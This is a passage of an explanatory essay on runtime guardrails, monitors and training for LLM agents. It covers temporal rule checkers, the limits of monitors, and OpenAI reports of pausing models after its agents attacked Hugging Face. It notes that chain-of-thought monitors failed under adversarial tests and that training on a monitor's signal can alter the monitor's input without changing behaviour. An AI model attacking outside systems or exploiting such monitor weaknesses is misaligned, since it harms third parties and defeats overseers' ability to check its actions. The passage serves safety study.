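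The difference in timing is small, because a classifier can also block a reply before the user sees it. The more important difference is how far ahead each mechanism looks. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a mental-health assistant instructed to recommend professional help when there is a risk of self-harm. The signs may build up over several exchanges, none of which would trigger an alarm on its own. A guardrail that assesses each reply separately can't combine these signs because it keeps no state between replies.

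They observe that language-model systems typically lack both a certified operating region, the set of conditions in which engineers have shown that the safety mechanism works, and a verified fallback with a precise rule for when it takes over. Robots often have both. Their own framework uses a second model to check candidate replies against adjustable constraints, and it can filter a reply, request another or redirect the conversation. They used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools, but they don't claim an absolute guarantee, because the system has to estimate a person's state and social norms are hard to define exactly.

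Other work also extends the check from one action to a whole run. *VIGIL* (2026) describes rules about the order and history of an agent's actions. It converts each decision into a logical formula, which an automatic solver checks to identify any action that breaks a rule. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates what the agent must do from what it may assume about its environment. It points out that an earlier rule system could require approval before a payment but not a receipt afterwards. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks the agent's plan against temporal rules before any of it runs.

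Guardrails can greatly reduce unsafe behaviour when engineers can state the danger precisely. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) cites a guardrail for robots controlled by language models that cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent. But a survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), finds that runtime monitors for agents still guarantee safety for only one step or a short horizon, and that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely. A robot that stops in front of an obstacle, for example, may avoid a collision without completing its task.

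### What the guardrail leaves to training

A runtime guardrail does not change a model's weights. ReGuard, for example, protected three agents without access to their weights. If an engineer switched it off, each agent would act as it did before ReGuard was added. Any tendency the model has to propose safe actions must therefore come from its training.

Language models complicate the earlier claim that a wrapper does not alter the learner's proposals. In the live test of ShieldAgent, the guardrail sent explanations back to the agent, which could use them to choose its next action. This feedback became part of the agent's input, so it could make later proposals safer without any training. The effect lasts only while the text stays in the input, because the weights are unchanged and produce the same tendencies as before in a new session without it.

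*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) presents the separation between its control layer and the underlying model as a strength. The layer's guarantees do not depend on whether the model is correct or aligned (behaves as its developers intend). This is the same as the Simplex argument, which is sound for the rules the layer can enforce but offers no protection against harms that no rule describes.

Developers can also train the model itself, which changes its weights, as a correction penalty does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a method that trains agents in an isolated environment, classifies their actions as benign, malicious or sensitive, and adjusts the reward accordingly.

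OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports on the internal use of a model that works on tasks for long periods. The company paused access after the model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. Before restoring access to a limited group, it improved the model's alignment on long tasks, which changed the learner itself, and added monitoring of whole runs, which is a wrapper around the learner.

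In August, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company's changes aimed to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment, which restricts what a model can reach, whatever it tries to do. OpenAI wrote that many workloads involving its new Astra models would stay paused until they moved to more secure environments. It was also expanding its monitoring of the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

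OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports the company's own tests of the model and its monitors separately. In alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Adversarial tests found that the chain-of-thought monitors could fail, so the model's better results do not show that the monitors also improved.

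The overview also describes keeping the chain of thought useful for monitoring as a core research goal. Developers may therefore choose not to train a model on its monitor's signal, because such training can change the monitor's input without changing the model's behavior. They then need another signal to make the model itself safer, such as the simulated consequences that Pandya and colleagues used to train their guardrail.
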